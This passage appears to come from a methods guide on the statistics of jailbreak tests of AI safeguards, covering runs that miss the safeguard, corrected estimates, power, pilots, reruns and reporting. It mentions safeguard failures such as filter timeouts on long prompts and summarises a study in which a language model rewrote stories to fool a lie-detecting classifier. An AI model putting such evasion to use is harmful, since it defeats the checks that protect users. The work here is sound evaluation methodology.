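The protected-only estimate is closer than the corrected one to the 10-point average in every row where the two differ, but this is a result of the invented rates. The protected-only estimate is wrong when long and short prompts have different jailbreak rates with the safeguard on (18% and 8%), and the corrected estimate is wrong when the safeguard reduces their jailbreak rates by different amounts (26 and 6 points). The corrected estimate does worse here because the second gap is 20 points and the first is only 10.

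The stronger reason to distrust the protected-only comparison is that it can make a useless safeguard look effective. If the safeguard had no effect, the protected short prompts would have a 14% jailbreak rate and the full baseline 20%, so the comparison would still show a six-point improvement. With 329 runs per arm, the difference would be statistically significant 48% of the time instead of 5%, and with 1,000 runs per arm, 92% of the time. The as-assigned and corrected differences would both average zero.

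Another option is to move the misses into the baseline arm, since a missed run is in effect a baseline run. Athey and Imbens call this an as-treated analysis and group it with per protocol among the methods that need much stronger assumptions. In this example it is worse than dropping the misses, because the long prompts count twice in the unprotected group. That group's rate rises to 24%, and the difference becomes 16 points.

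### Dropping the same prompts from both arms

A simple way to repair the protected-only analysis is to drop the missed prompts from the baseline arm as well. That leaves 263 short prompts in each arm, with rates of 14% and 8%. The 6-point difference matches the corrected estimate and is more precise, with a standard error of 2.7 points instead of 3.7, because the long prompts no longer add noise. Power is 60%, compared with 37% for the other two valid analyses. The gap between 6 and 10 points remains, because there is still no protected run of a long prompt.

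If a prompt misses the safeguard in only some runs, the evaluator can drop each missed run together with a baseline run of the same prompt. In the second row of the table, this gives 8.5 points, again the same as the corrected estimate.

Matching by prompt fails when a miss depends on the answer. The earlier output filter, for example, blocks half of the harmful answers it reads but times out on half of all harmful answers and an eighth of the others. If every prompt has a 20% chance of a harmful answer, the runs in which the filter finishes are disproportionately harmless and have a jailbreak rate of 6.25%, while baseline runs of the same prompts have a rate of 20%. The matched difference is 13.75 points, but the filter would lower the rate by only 10 points if it read every answer. The corrected estimate is 6.25 points, which is the true effect among the answers the filter read.

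Bansak (2017), in *A Generalized Approach to Power Analysis for Local Average Treatment Effects*, reprints counts from Gerber and Green's canvassing experiment in New Haven, where the outcome was whether a person voted. Canvassers were assigned to visit 2,650 people and reached 869. Turnout was 57.7% among those reached, 43.5% among those not reached, and 44.2% in the control group. Comparing only the people reached with the control group, which is like analysing only the protected runs, gives an effect of 13.5 points. Comparing everyone assigned a visit with the control group gives about 4.0 points, and dividing that by the 33% reached gives a corrected estimate of 12.1. The protected-only comparison overstates the effect by more than a point because the people who answered the door were slightly more likely to vote anyway.

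### A simulation of both methods

Papazoglou, Waddingham and Young (2025), in *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance*, compared per-protocol and instrumental-variable analyses in simulated trials. They based the simulations on a real trial of how a machine that keeps the airway open during sleep affects blood pressure in pregnant women. They ran each scenario 500 times, with 350 participants per simulated trial and a true average effect of −5 mmHg.

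A test with missed safeguards is most like the scenarios in which some people assigned to the treatment never get it and nobody in the control group does. When chance alone decided who missed the treatment, the per-protocol and corrected estimates were both right on average, but the per-protocol estimate had less than half the mean squared error (0.008 against 0.021). The protected-only estimate has the same advantage in the running example.

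The methods gave different results when people whose blood pressure would have been low anyway never took the treatment. In those simulations, the true effect among compliers was −5.51. The corrected estimate also averaged −5.51, while the per-protocol estimate averaged −5.00. The 95% intervals for the per-protocol estimate contained the true effect among compliers in only 1% of simulations, compared with 97% for the corrected estimate.

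Per protocol did match the average effect over all participants, however, apparently because of how the researchers generated the data. They drew each participant's treated and untreated blood pressure independently, so the people who took the treatment had typical treated outcomes even though their untreated outcomes were unusual. The match would carry over to a protected-only analysis of a jailbreak test if long and short prompts had the same jailbreak rate with the safeguard on. That could be nearly true of a safeguard that stops almost everything, but the evaluator would be assuming it for prompts on which the safeguard has never run.

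When participants could receive only part of the treatment, the per-protocol estimate was closer to the effect among compliers than the corrected estimate was in the non-random scenarios where no controls were treated. All the outcomes were continuous, so the size of the errors may differ for yes-or-no scores.

### What the correction assumes

The correction relies on a cancellation that requires the two arms to start with equally vulnerable prompts. Random assignment or a shared prompt set provides this, but the cancellation also depends on conditions that randomisation cannot guarantee.

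The most demanding condition is the exclusion restriction, which requires that assignment affect the score only through the safeguard operating. If the new safeguard comes with a rewritten system prompt, runs that miss the classifier still get that prompt, and their jailbreak rate may not match the baseline's. Partial protection also breaks the condition. In the earlier case of an input filter that works throughout and an output filter that is down for 20% of runs, the measured difference is 9 points. Counting the 20% as complete misses and dividing by 0.8 gives 11.25 points, which overstates the effect of the full safeguard.

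In the trial behind the simulation study, the estimated effect depended heavily on the analysis. Blood pressure fell by 2.2 mmHg more in the treatment group than in the control group when patients were analysed as assigned, and by 3.2 mmHg more in the per-protocol analysis. About 33% of the treatment group complied. Dividing 2.2 by 0.33 gives an estimated effect of 6.7 mmHg among those who complied, assuming that the other two-thirds got no benefit from the hours they did use the machine.

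Monotonicity rules out runs that would get the safeguard only if assigned to the baseline. This is easy to satisfy in software unless a script has swapped some of the model names. One run's assignment also must not affect another run's result. This condition can fail if safeguard runs overload a shared server or if a run inherits another conversation's fallback model.

Finally, enough runs must get the safeguard. If none do, the divisor is zero and there is no corrected estimate. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found in simulations that a divisor close to zero could badly bias the estimate, although the false alarm rate did not rise.

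The correction is also unsuitable for many comparisons of two safeguarded models, because the missed runs in the two arms come from different unprotected models, so their effects on the measured difference do not cancel. In the earlier example with unprotected rates of 80% and 50%, dividing the measured difference of 14 points by 0.8 gives 17.5 points, but the true difference between the protected variants is 10 points. If the misses are independent, dropping them from both arms gives the true difference.

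### Power for the corrected estimate

Researchers often use the inverse-square rule to plan for a corrected estimate. Bansak argues that it can give very poor guidance, because it holds only under three conditions:

- people who never take the treatment have the same average outcome as untreated compliers
- people who always take it have the same average outcome as treated compliers
- the outcome has the same variance in every group

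Bansak simulated trials with 20% compliers, for which the rule gave a power of 87%. The simulated power matched that figure when the conditions held, but was between 19% and 54% when they did not.

The long prompts violate the first condition because their baseline jailbreak rate is far higher than that of the short prompts. Suppose the evaluator correctly expects the safeguard to lower the rate on short prompts from 14% to 8%, and 20% of runs to miss the safeguard. Detecting that fall would take 426 runs per arm with no misses, and multiplying by 1/0.8² to account for the misses gives 665. At that size, the corrected estimate has only about 64% power. Bansak's variance formula gives a requirement of about 960 runs per arm, close to the 987 needed for the as-assigned test.

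Bansak also finds that a test of the corrected estimate can have different power from an as-assigned test of the same data. In one simulated population with 30% compliers, the as-assigned test had 77% power and the corrected test had 61%. In another, with 20% compliers, the corrected test had more power, 34% against 25%. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found identical p-values because their shuffling test holds the divisor fixed. Bansak's test divides the corrected estimate by its own standard error, which also reflects the uncertainty in the share of compliers and how that share is related to the outcome.

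When 80% of runs get the safeguard, Bansak's formula gives nearly the same standard error as dividing the as-assigned error by 0.8. With 329 runs per arm, the two methods give 3.54 and 3.55 points if misses are independent, and 3.66 and 3.70 if every long prompt misses. An evaluator can avoid the discrepancy altogether by using the as-assigned test to decide whether there is an effect and the corrected estimate to measure its size.

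Bansak derives limits on the required sample size for an evaluator who knows little about the runs that will miss the safeguard. They can be calculated from just the share of compliers and the size of the effect in standard deviations. In the running example, the 10-point effect is about 0.27 standard deviations, and the limits are 274 and 382 runs per arm. If the missed runs are at least as likely as the others to end in a jailbreak, the upper limit falls to 328. These limits apply to the effect among runs that get the safeguard, so they will be too low if the evaluator plans for 10 points and the protected prompts benefit by only 6.

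### Running the missed prompts again

A patient who did not take the drug cannot go back and take it at the same point in the illness. Athey and Imbens quote Holland's phrase for the general difficulty, the "fundamental problem of causal inference", which is that we can observe only one of each unit's two possible outcomes. The method of Chaibub Neto and colleagues comes about as close to a repeat as medicine can. A phone app would repeatedly prompt one person with Parkinson's disease to do a tapping test, with the timing randomly set to before or after taking medication. But the person can ignore the prompts, and their condition varies from one test to the next.

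A language model normally starts each new conversation in the same state, so an evaluator can resend a missed prompt and check the record to confirm that the safeguard operated. In the long-prompt example, this means raising the time limit and repeating about 66 runs. The jailbreak rate is then 18% for the long prompts and 10% for the whole safeguard arm. The difference between the arms is 10 points, which is the average benefit that none of the three analyses estimated correctly, and the test has 95% power to detect it. Without reruns, the as-assigned test would need 658 more runs in each arm to detect the diluted difference with 80% power.

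Rerunning misses also reduces the total number of runs when misses are independent. The evaluator needs 199 protected runs and 199 baseline runs. If a fifth of attempts miss the safeguard, getting 199 protected runs takes about 249 attempts, which brings the total to 448 runs, compared with 658 for the as-assigned test.

The evaluator has to rerun every miss, whether or not it ended in a jailbreak. An evaluator reading through the jailbreaks may notice that the classifier was off in some of them and rerun only those. If the safeguard has no effect and 20% of runs independently miss it, this lowers the safeguard arm's jailbreak rate from 20% to 16.8%, because rerunning only jailbreaks can remove them but never add any.

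Rerunning every miss, like ordinary retries, gives a biased result if misses depend on the answer. With the output filter that times out mostly on harmful answers, repeating each run until the filter finishes favours harmless answers and gives the same false 13.75 points as matching by prompt. It is better to keep the original answer and send the saved text through the filter again with more time. An evaluator can also run the baseline model's saved answers through the filter to see what happens to the same answer with and without it, a comparison that Holland's problem makes impossible for a patient. Reusing saved answers works for a filter that only reads finished text. A system prompt or refusal training changes what the model writes, so it needs a new run.

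Some runs will miss the safeguard however often the evaluator repeats them. If a prompt is longer than the filter can read, the evaluator cannot confirm that the safeguard was applied to it without changing the filter or splitting the text, and either change would mean testing a different safeguard.

Reruns also can't measure the delivered effect, because nobody repeats a customer's request after the filter times out. In the long-prompt example, the jailbreak rate for customers would be 15.2%, not the 10% found after the reruns. The evaluator should therefore keep the first attempt at every prompt, even after replacing it in the estimate of the operating effect. The first attempts give the delivered effect of 4.8 points without further runs. Fixing the timeout would lower the jailbreak rate on these prompts by another 5.2 points.

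## Planning a test from pilot to report

Before calculating a sample size, an evaluator has to decide whether the test should measure the operating effect or the delivered effect, because this determines whether the misses still need a correction. Suppose a company will deploy a classifier only if it lowers the customers' jailbreak rate by at least 8 points, from 20% to 12%. This is a delivered effect and already includes the misses, so the evaluator can put 20% and 12% straight into the sample size formula and get 329 runs per arm. Correcting these rates for an expected 20% of misses would count the misses twice and give 535. If the company instead asks for 10 points on the requests that the classifier reads, the correction is necessary, and it leads to the same 329. (The first calculation assumes that the classifier misses the same share of requests in deployment as in the test.)

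### The smallest difference that matters

The test should be planned to detect the smallest difference in jailbreak rates that would change the release decision. That difference depends on the safeguard's price, the delay it adds and how many requests it wrongly blocks, so it can be much smaller than the difference the developers hope for. If a filter with few drawbacks would be worth deploying for a 5-point fall, the test needs 906 runs per arm before any correction for runs that miss the safeguard. With 199 runs per arm, which is enough to detect a 10-point fall, the test would have 26% power to detect a 5-point fall.

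When the budget fixes the number of runs, the evaluator can still report the smallest difference those runs can reliably detect. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses 50 prompts for each combination of model, attack and task, partly because paid interfaces make larger samples expensive. The paper states that near a success rate of 50%, this sample can detect differences of about 28 percentage points, and that pooling four tasks lowers the figure to about 14. Neither sample is large enough for a reader who would act on a 10-point difference, which would take 392 runs per arm to detect.

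The choice of prompts also affects how many runs are needed. If a stronger set of attacks succeeds 50% of the time on the baseline model and the safeguard halves that, 58 runs per arm are enough. Kaur shows how much the choice can matter in tests of a single model. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on an acceptably safe one. One failure of that attack is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 runs without a jailbreak on a benchmark where the unsafe model's jailbreak rate is 0.1% and the safe model's is 0.05%. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time on both models gives no evidence of safety whether it succeeds or fails.

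Prompts chosen because they succeeded in an earlier run need fresh runs on both variants. If the baseline jailbreak rate is 20% and repeat runs of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, a prompt that succeeded once will succeed again 60% of the time. Comparing the original scores with new safeguard runs would then show the jailbreak rate falling 40 points, from 100% to 60%, even if the safeguard did nothing.

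### What to measure in the pilot

A pilot can estimate the baseline jailbreak rate, the share of runs that miss the safeguard, the share of lost runs and the correlation between repeats, but it is a poor guide to the safeguard's effect. With 100 runs per arm, the standard error of the difference in jailbreak rates is 5 percentage points, so a true difference of 10 points could easily appear as 4 or 16.

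To measure the miss share, the evaluator runs the main test's script on a sample of its prompts, at the planned speed, and records evidence of whether the safeguard was applied in each run. For a classifier, this evidence is its verdict and whether the verdict took effect. For a system prompt, it is the full text of the request as sent, and for refusal training, it is the identifier of the model that answered. The evaluator can also mix in control prompts that the classifier blocks whenever it runs. A control prompt that gets through in the safeguard arm is a miss, and one that the new classifier blocks in the baseline arm is contamination. Control prompts need the same range of lengths and routes as the attacks, because timeouts that affect only long prompts can't be detected with short ones.

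Suppose the pilot finds 8 misses in 100 runs. The 95% Wilson interval for the miss share is about 4% to 15%. The running example requires 241 runs per arm if the miss share is 8%, and 288 if it is 15%. If 10% of runs end without a score, the evaluator has to start 320 runs per arm to get 288 scores.

A larger pilot would narrow the interval. With 20 misses in 250 runs, the interval would be 5% to 12%, and planning for a 12% miss rate takes 266 runs per arm. But the pilot would need 150 more runs to save only 44 in the main test.

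Spreading the pilot over several days and checking where the misses fall is more useful. If the misses come in bursts with a design effect of 4, the 100 runs give only as much information as 25 independent runs, and the interval for the miss rate widens to 2% to 25%. If all 8 misses fall on long prompts, the dilution formula no longer applies. With the invented rates used earlier for long and short prompts, the measured difference would be 7.9 points instead of 9.2, and the test would need 336 runs per arm instead of 241.

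The baseline rate is uncertain as well. Twenty jailbreaks in 100 pilot runs are compatible with a true rate of 13% to 29%. At 29%, detecting a 10-point fall takes 286 runs per arm even if no run misses the safeguard.

### Planning for the worst or revising midway

An evaluator who has only the pilot can plan for the upper end of the interval. The table shows the power of a test with 241 or 288 scored runs per arm, depending on the true miss share:

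| True miss share | Power with 241 runs | Power with 288 runs | Runs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 84% | 90% | 219 |
| 8% | 80% | 87% | 241 |
| 15% | 73% | 80% | 288 |
| 25% | 61% | 69% | 379 |

If the true share is 8%, planning for 15% adds 94 runs across the two arms. For single prompts, the extra runs are worth it to avoid revising the sample size later. When each run is a day-long agent task, or an expert scores every answer, it may be better to start with the smaller sample size and revise it midway.

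The testers could recalculate the sample size after 120 runs in each arm by putting the miss share observed so far into the formula, keeping the final number between 241 and 400 per arm. That early estimate of the share is still noisy, so if the true share is 15%, the revised number will usually fall between about 245 and 340.

Looking at results in the middle of a test normally raises the false alarm rate. An evaluator who tests at the halfway point, stops if the difference is significant and otherwise continues to the end has a false alarm rate of about 8%, not 5%. Using the miss share to set the number of runs doesn't raise the rate if misses don't depend on the answers. The miss share contains no scores, so when the safeguard has no effect, the delivery log gives no information about which runs will be jailbreaks. The final test therefore has a 5% false alarm rate for every number of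 runs the rule could give, and 5% overall.

This argument fails if the person choosing the number can also see the scores. Żebrowska, Posch and Magirr (2015), in *Maximum type I error rate inflation from sample size reassessment*, studied trials in which analysts see patients' outcomes but not their treatments. A second measurement, such as the level of drug in the blood, can reveal who got the drug. An analyst who fully exploited this could raise a nominal 2.5% false alarm rate to 6.2%. In an example based on a multiple sclerosis drug that sharply lowers the count of one type of white blood cell, the maximum was between 5.4% and 5.9%. It fell to about 3.5% when the second half of the trial was limited to between 200 and 1,600 patients.

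These figures are upper bounds, and no honest analyst would follow the rule that produces them. But a delivery log shows which arm a run belongs to even more plainly than a blood test does for a patient, since any run with a verdict from the new classifier received the safeguard. Żebrowska and colleagues conclude that the rule for adding runs has to be algorithmic, binding and written in advance. An option to add runs is not enough, because the evaluator might use it only when the results look disappointing.

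An AI evaluator can easily comply by saving all the answers and scoring none of them until the number of runs is final. Even then, if harmful answers are more likely to time out, a low miss share is a sign of few jailbreaks in the safeguard arm. The rule would then tend to stop the test early when that arm had few jailbreaks by chance. An evaluator who finds in the pilot that harmful answers time out more often should fix the number of runs in advance.

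Drug regulators make a similar distinction. The FDA, the American regulator, covers adaptations based on comparative data and those based on non-comparative data in separate sections of its guidance. According to RAPS's *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors*, a draft international guideline calls for stricter measures when the people revising the sample size can see results by treatment.

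Trialists also revise the sample size using outcomes pooled across the arms. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* does this for trials of diagnostic tests, to preserve power without affecting the false alarm rate. The equivalent here is the pooled jailbreak rate of the two model variants. It is harder to interpret than the miss share, because a low rate can mean either that the baseline model is robust or that the safeguard is effective.

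Any such rule needs separate counts of lost runs and runs that miss the safeguard. The trial protocol *Effects of music medicine on anxiety among primigravida mothers of preterm neonates* includes a midway estimate of an "attrition/non-compliance rate", but calculates it only from participants who did not complete the day 7 assessment, so someone who completed the assessment without ever listening to the music would not count. In a safeguard test, combining losses and misses this way would hide the misses, which increase the number of runs needed more than losses do.

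### Repairing delivery or adding runs

Suppose a repair costs *R* and lowers the miss share from *d* to *d′*, and each run costs *a*, including the judge. Without the repair, the test needs n(d) runs per arm, and with it n(d′). Since the saving applies to both arms, the repair is cheaper when:

R < 2a · [n(d) − n(d′)]

In the running example, removing a 15% miss share lowers the requirement from 288 runs per arm to 199, which saves 178 runs. If an engineer can fix the script for $400, the repair pays for itself when a run costs more than $400/178, or about $2.25. Smaller differences make repair attractive at much lower prices:

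| Jailbreak rates | Runs saved by removing 15% misses | Run price above which a $400 repair is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 178 | $2.25 |
| 20% and 15% | 738 | $0.54 |
| 20% and 18% | 4,740 | $0.08 |

The evaluator pays for a repair once but pays for the extra runs in every test. If the company repeats the comparison for ten model versions, the price per run at which the repair breaks even falls to a tenth. A repair also helps when misses occur on the most vulnerable prompts, because extra runs restore the test's statistical power but don't supply the missing information about those prompts.

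When the fault lies in a vendor's service and the evaluator can't repair it, rerunning every miss is the better option if the misses are independent of the answers. At a miss share of 15%, this takes about 434 runs in all, compared with 576 for the as-assigned test.

### Software for the standard case

*GenTwoArmsTrialSize* (Soltanifar, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a free package for the statistical language R that corrects for both noncompliance and lost patients. It handles continuous measurements, yes-or-no results, times to an event and ordered categories. It can test whether two treatments differ, whether one is better or no worse by a set margin, and whether they are equivalent. For yes-or-no results, the user enters the two expected rates, a noncompliance rate for each arm and a single loss rate for the whole trial into the function getSizeProp. The package mixes the expected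 rates as in the dilution formula, calculates the sample size and divides it by the share of patients who stay.

The package's published formula gives about 316 runs per arm for the running example with 15% misses and 10% losses, slightly below the 320 given above. The package uses the same variance for the threshold and the power, as do the calculators that give 197 instead of 199.

The paper's main example is a trial of devices for repairing aneurysms. Its planners needed 724 patients and raised this to 804 to allow for 10% dropping out, but they did not allow for noncompliance. If 3% of each group had in effect received the other group's device, the trial would have needed 910 patients. With 804, its power would have been 75.5% instead of 80%.

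An evaluator should enter the noncompliance found in the pilot separately for each arm, because the split affects the sample size. With total noncompliance held at 20%, the running example needs 312 runs per arm if the two arms share it equally and 329 if all of it consists of misses in the safeguard arm. Soltanifar and colleagues also suggest that assuming equal noncompliance is the cautious choice, because it gave the largest samples in their table. But the unequal pairs in that table have less noncompliance in total, such as 5% in one arm and 3% in the other, compared with 5% in both.

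The package doesn't cover small samples that need a continuity correction, trials that assign whole clusters, more than two arms, or designs that change midway. It also doesn't report power directly, but the paper shows how to compute it with a root-finding function. The package's formula doesn't account for misses that depend on the prompt or loss rates that differ between arms.

### Power by simulation

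When no formula fits, the evaluator can simulate the whole test many times on a computer and count how often it detects the safeguard's effect:

1. Choose a number of prompts and a number of runs per prompt on each variant.
2. Draw each prompt's length and its jailbreak rates without and with the safeguard, so that vulnerable prompts can benefit more than others.
3. Put the runs in the order in which the script will send them, divide them into batches, and draw which batches fall in an outage.
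4. Draw which safeguard runs miss the safeguard. The chance is 100% in an outage and otherwise depends on the prompt. Draw any contamination in the baseline arm.
5. Draw each run's result from the rate that applies to what the run received, and then add the judge's errors.
6. Draw which runs end without a score, with a higher chance for jailbreaks if the pilot suggests this.
7. Apply the planned test exactly as the analysis will, including its rules for misses and lost runs, and record whether it declares a difference.
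8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 several thousand times. The share of repetitions with a declared difference is the power.
9. Change the number of prompts until the power reaches 80%.

With 1,000 repetitions, the standard error of an estimated power of 80% is 1.3 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is 0.4. Before relying on the program, the evaluator should run it on cases with a known answer. The program should give about 80% power for 199 runs per arm when no runs miss the safeguard, for 329 when 20% miss it independently, and for 987 when every long prompt misses it.

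The evaluator should also set the safeguard's effect to zero and check that the program reports a difference about 5% of the time. This check can expose flaws in the design as well as in the code. In the earlier example, where a useless safeguard delays half of the jailbreaks past the time limit, a test that drops the lost runs would report a difference in about 87% of simulations with 329 runs per arm.

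In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) used a pilot and simulations to plan an experiment in which people and a language model rewrote true and invented stories to fool a classifier that detects lies. They wanted to know whether the gap between human and machine attackers differed for true and invented stories. They took the effect and the variation between stories from a pilot of 386 attacks, then simulated 1,000 datasets for each candidate sample size. When every simulated dataset reused the pilot's stories, 304 attacks gave 76% power and 456 gave 93%. They also simulated datasets with 262 stories spread over 13 to 17 topics. With the effect set to zero, the false alarm rate was about 5% in both kinds of simulation.

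Because pilots can exaggerate effects, the researchers repeated the simulations with 75%, 50% and 25% of the pilot's estimated effect. At 50%, the test with the pilot's stories needed 1,216 attacks to keep 80% power. At 25%, no sample size they tried was large enough. They chose a target of 650, allowing for about 10% exclusions, and collected 660.

The researchers ended up excluding 24% of the attacks, which left 501. They excluded 32% of the human attacks but only 16% of the model's. Many of the human exclusions depended on the text itself, since the researchers dropped the 70 rewrites that raters had judged least faithful to the original story. Simulating the exclusions, as in step 6 above, could have shown how they would affect the comparison. The final analysis also used a threshold of 1% where the simulations had used 5%, which would lower a power of 93% to about 80%. The effect was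 so large that it showed anyway, but changes like these could more easily hide the effect of a modest safeguard.

### What the report must state

A reader can check a comparison only if the report says what happened to the runs in each arm. For the running example with 320 runs started per arm, the record might be:

| | Baseline arm | Safeguard arm |
|---|---|---|
| Runs assigned | 320 | 320 |
| New safeguard operated | 0 (contaminated) | 272 (protected) |
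| New safeguard did not operate | 320 | 48 (missed) |
| Lost | 32 | 32 (27 protected, 5 missed) |
| Jailbreaks among scored runs with the safeguard | none to score | 24 of 245 |
| Jailbreaks among scored runs without it | 58 of 288 | 9 of 43 |

From these counts, a reader can calculate that the as-assigned difference is 8.7 points, the protected-only difference 10.3 and the corrected difference 10.2. The worst-case bounds for the lost runs are −2.2 and 17.8 points. The reader could calculate none of this from "20% against 10%" alone. The same counts by prompt type would show whether the misses occurred on the most vulnerable prompts.

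The evaluator also has to report how they scored each kind of run, including whether a block counted as a refusal or an error, which model's answer counted after a fallback, and how they treated empty answers, answers cut off at a token limit, and retries. Pfründer and colleagues have a useful example in a table that lists each language model's exact version, access route, month of use, settings and prompts. The table also notes that they kept outputs cut off at the token limit and that the provider chose the numerical precision.

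The report should give the judge's version and instructions, its error rates on hand-labelled answers from both arms, and the number of verdicts used for each score. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* treats 5% as a typical share of verdicts that change when Claude or Gemini judges the same item again. Monteuuis and colleagues also found that the success rates they measured changed with the number of harmful verdicts required to count a success.

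Finally, the report should give the planned number of runs, the smallest difference the test was meant to detect, any rule for changing the number of runs, and the date the evaluator set all three. If the test finds no significant difference, the report should also give the confidence interval. For example, if the interval for the reduction in jailbreak rate runs from −2 to 9 points, the safeguard might still be worth deploying.
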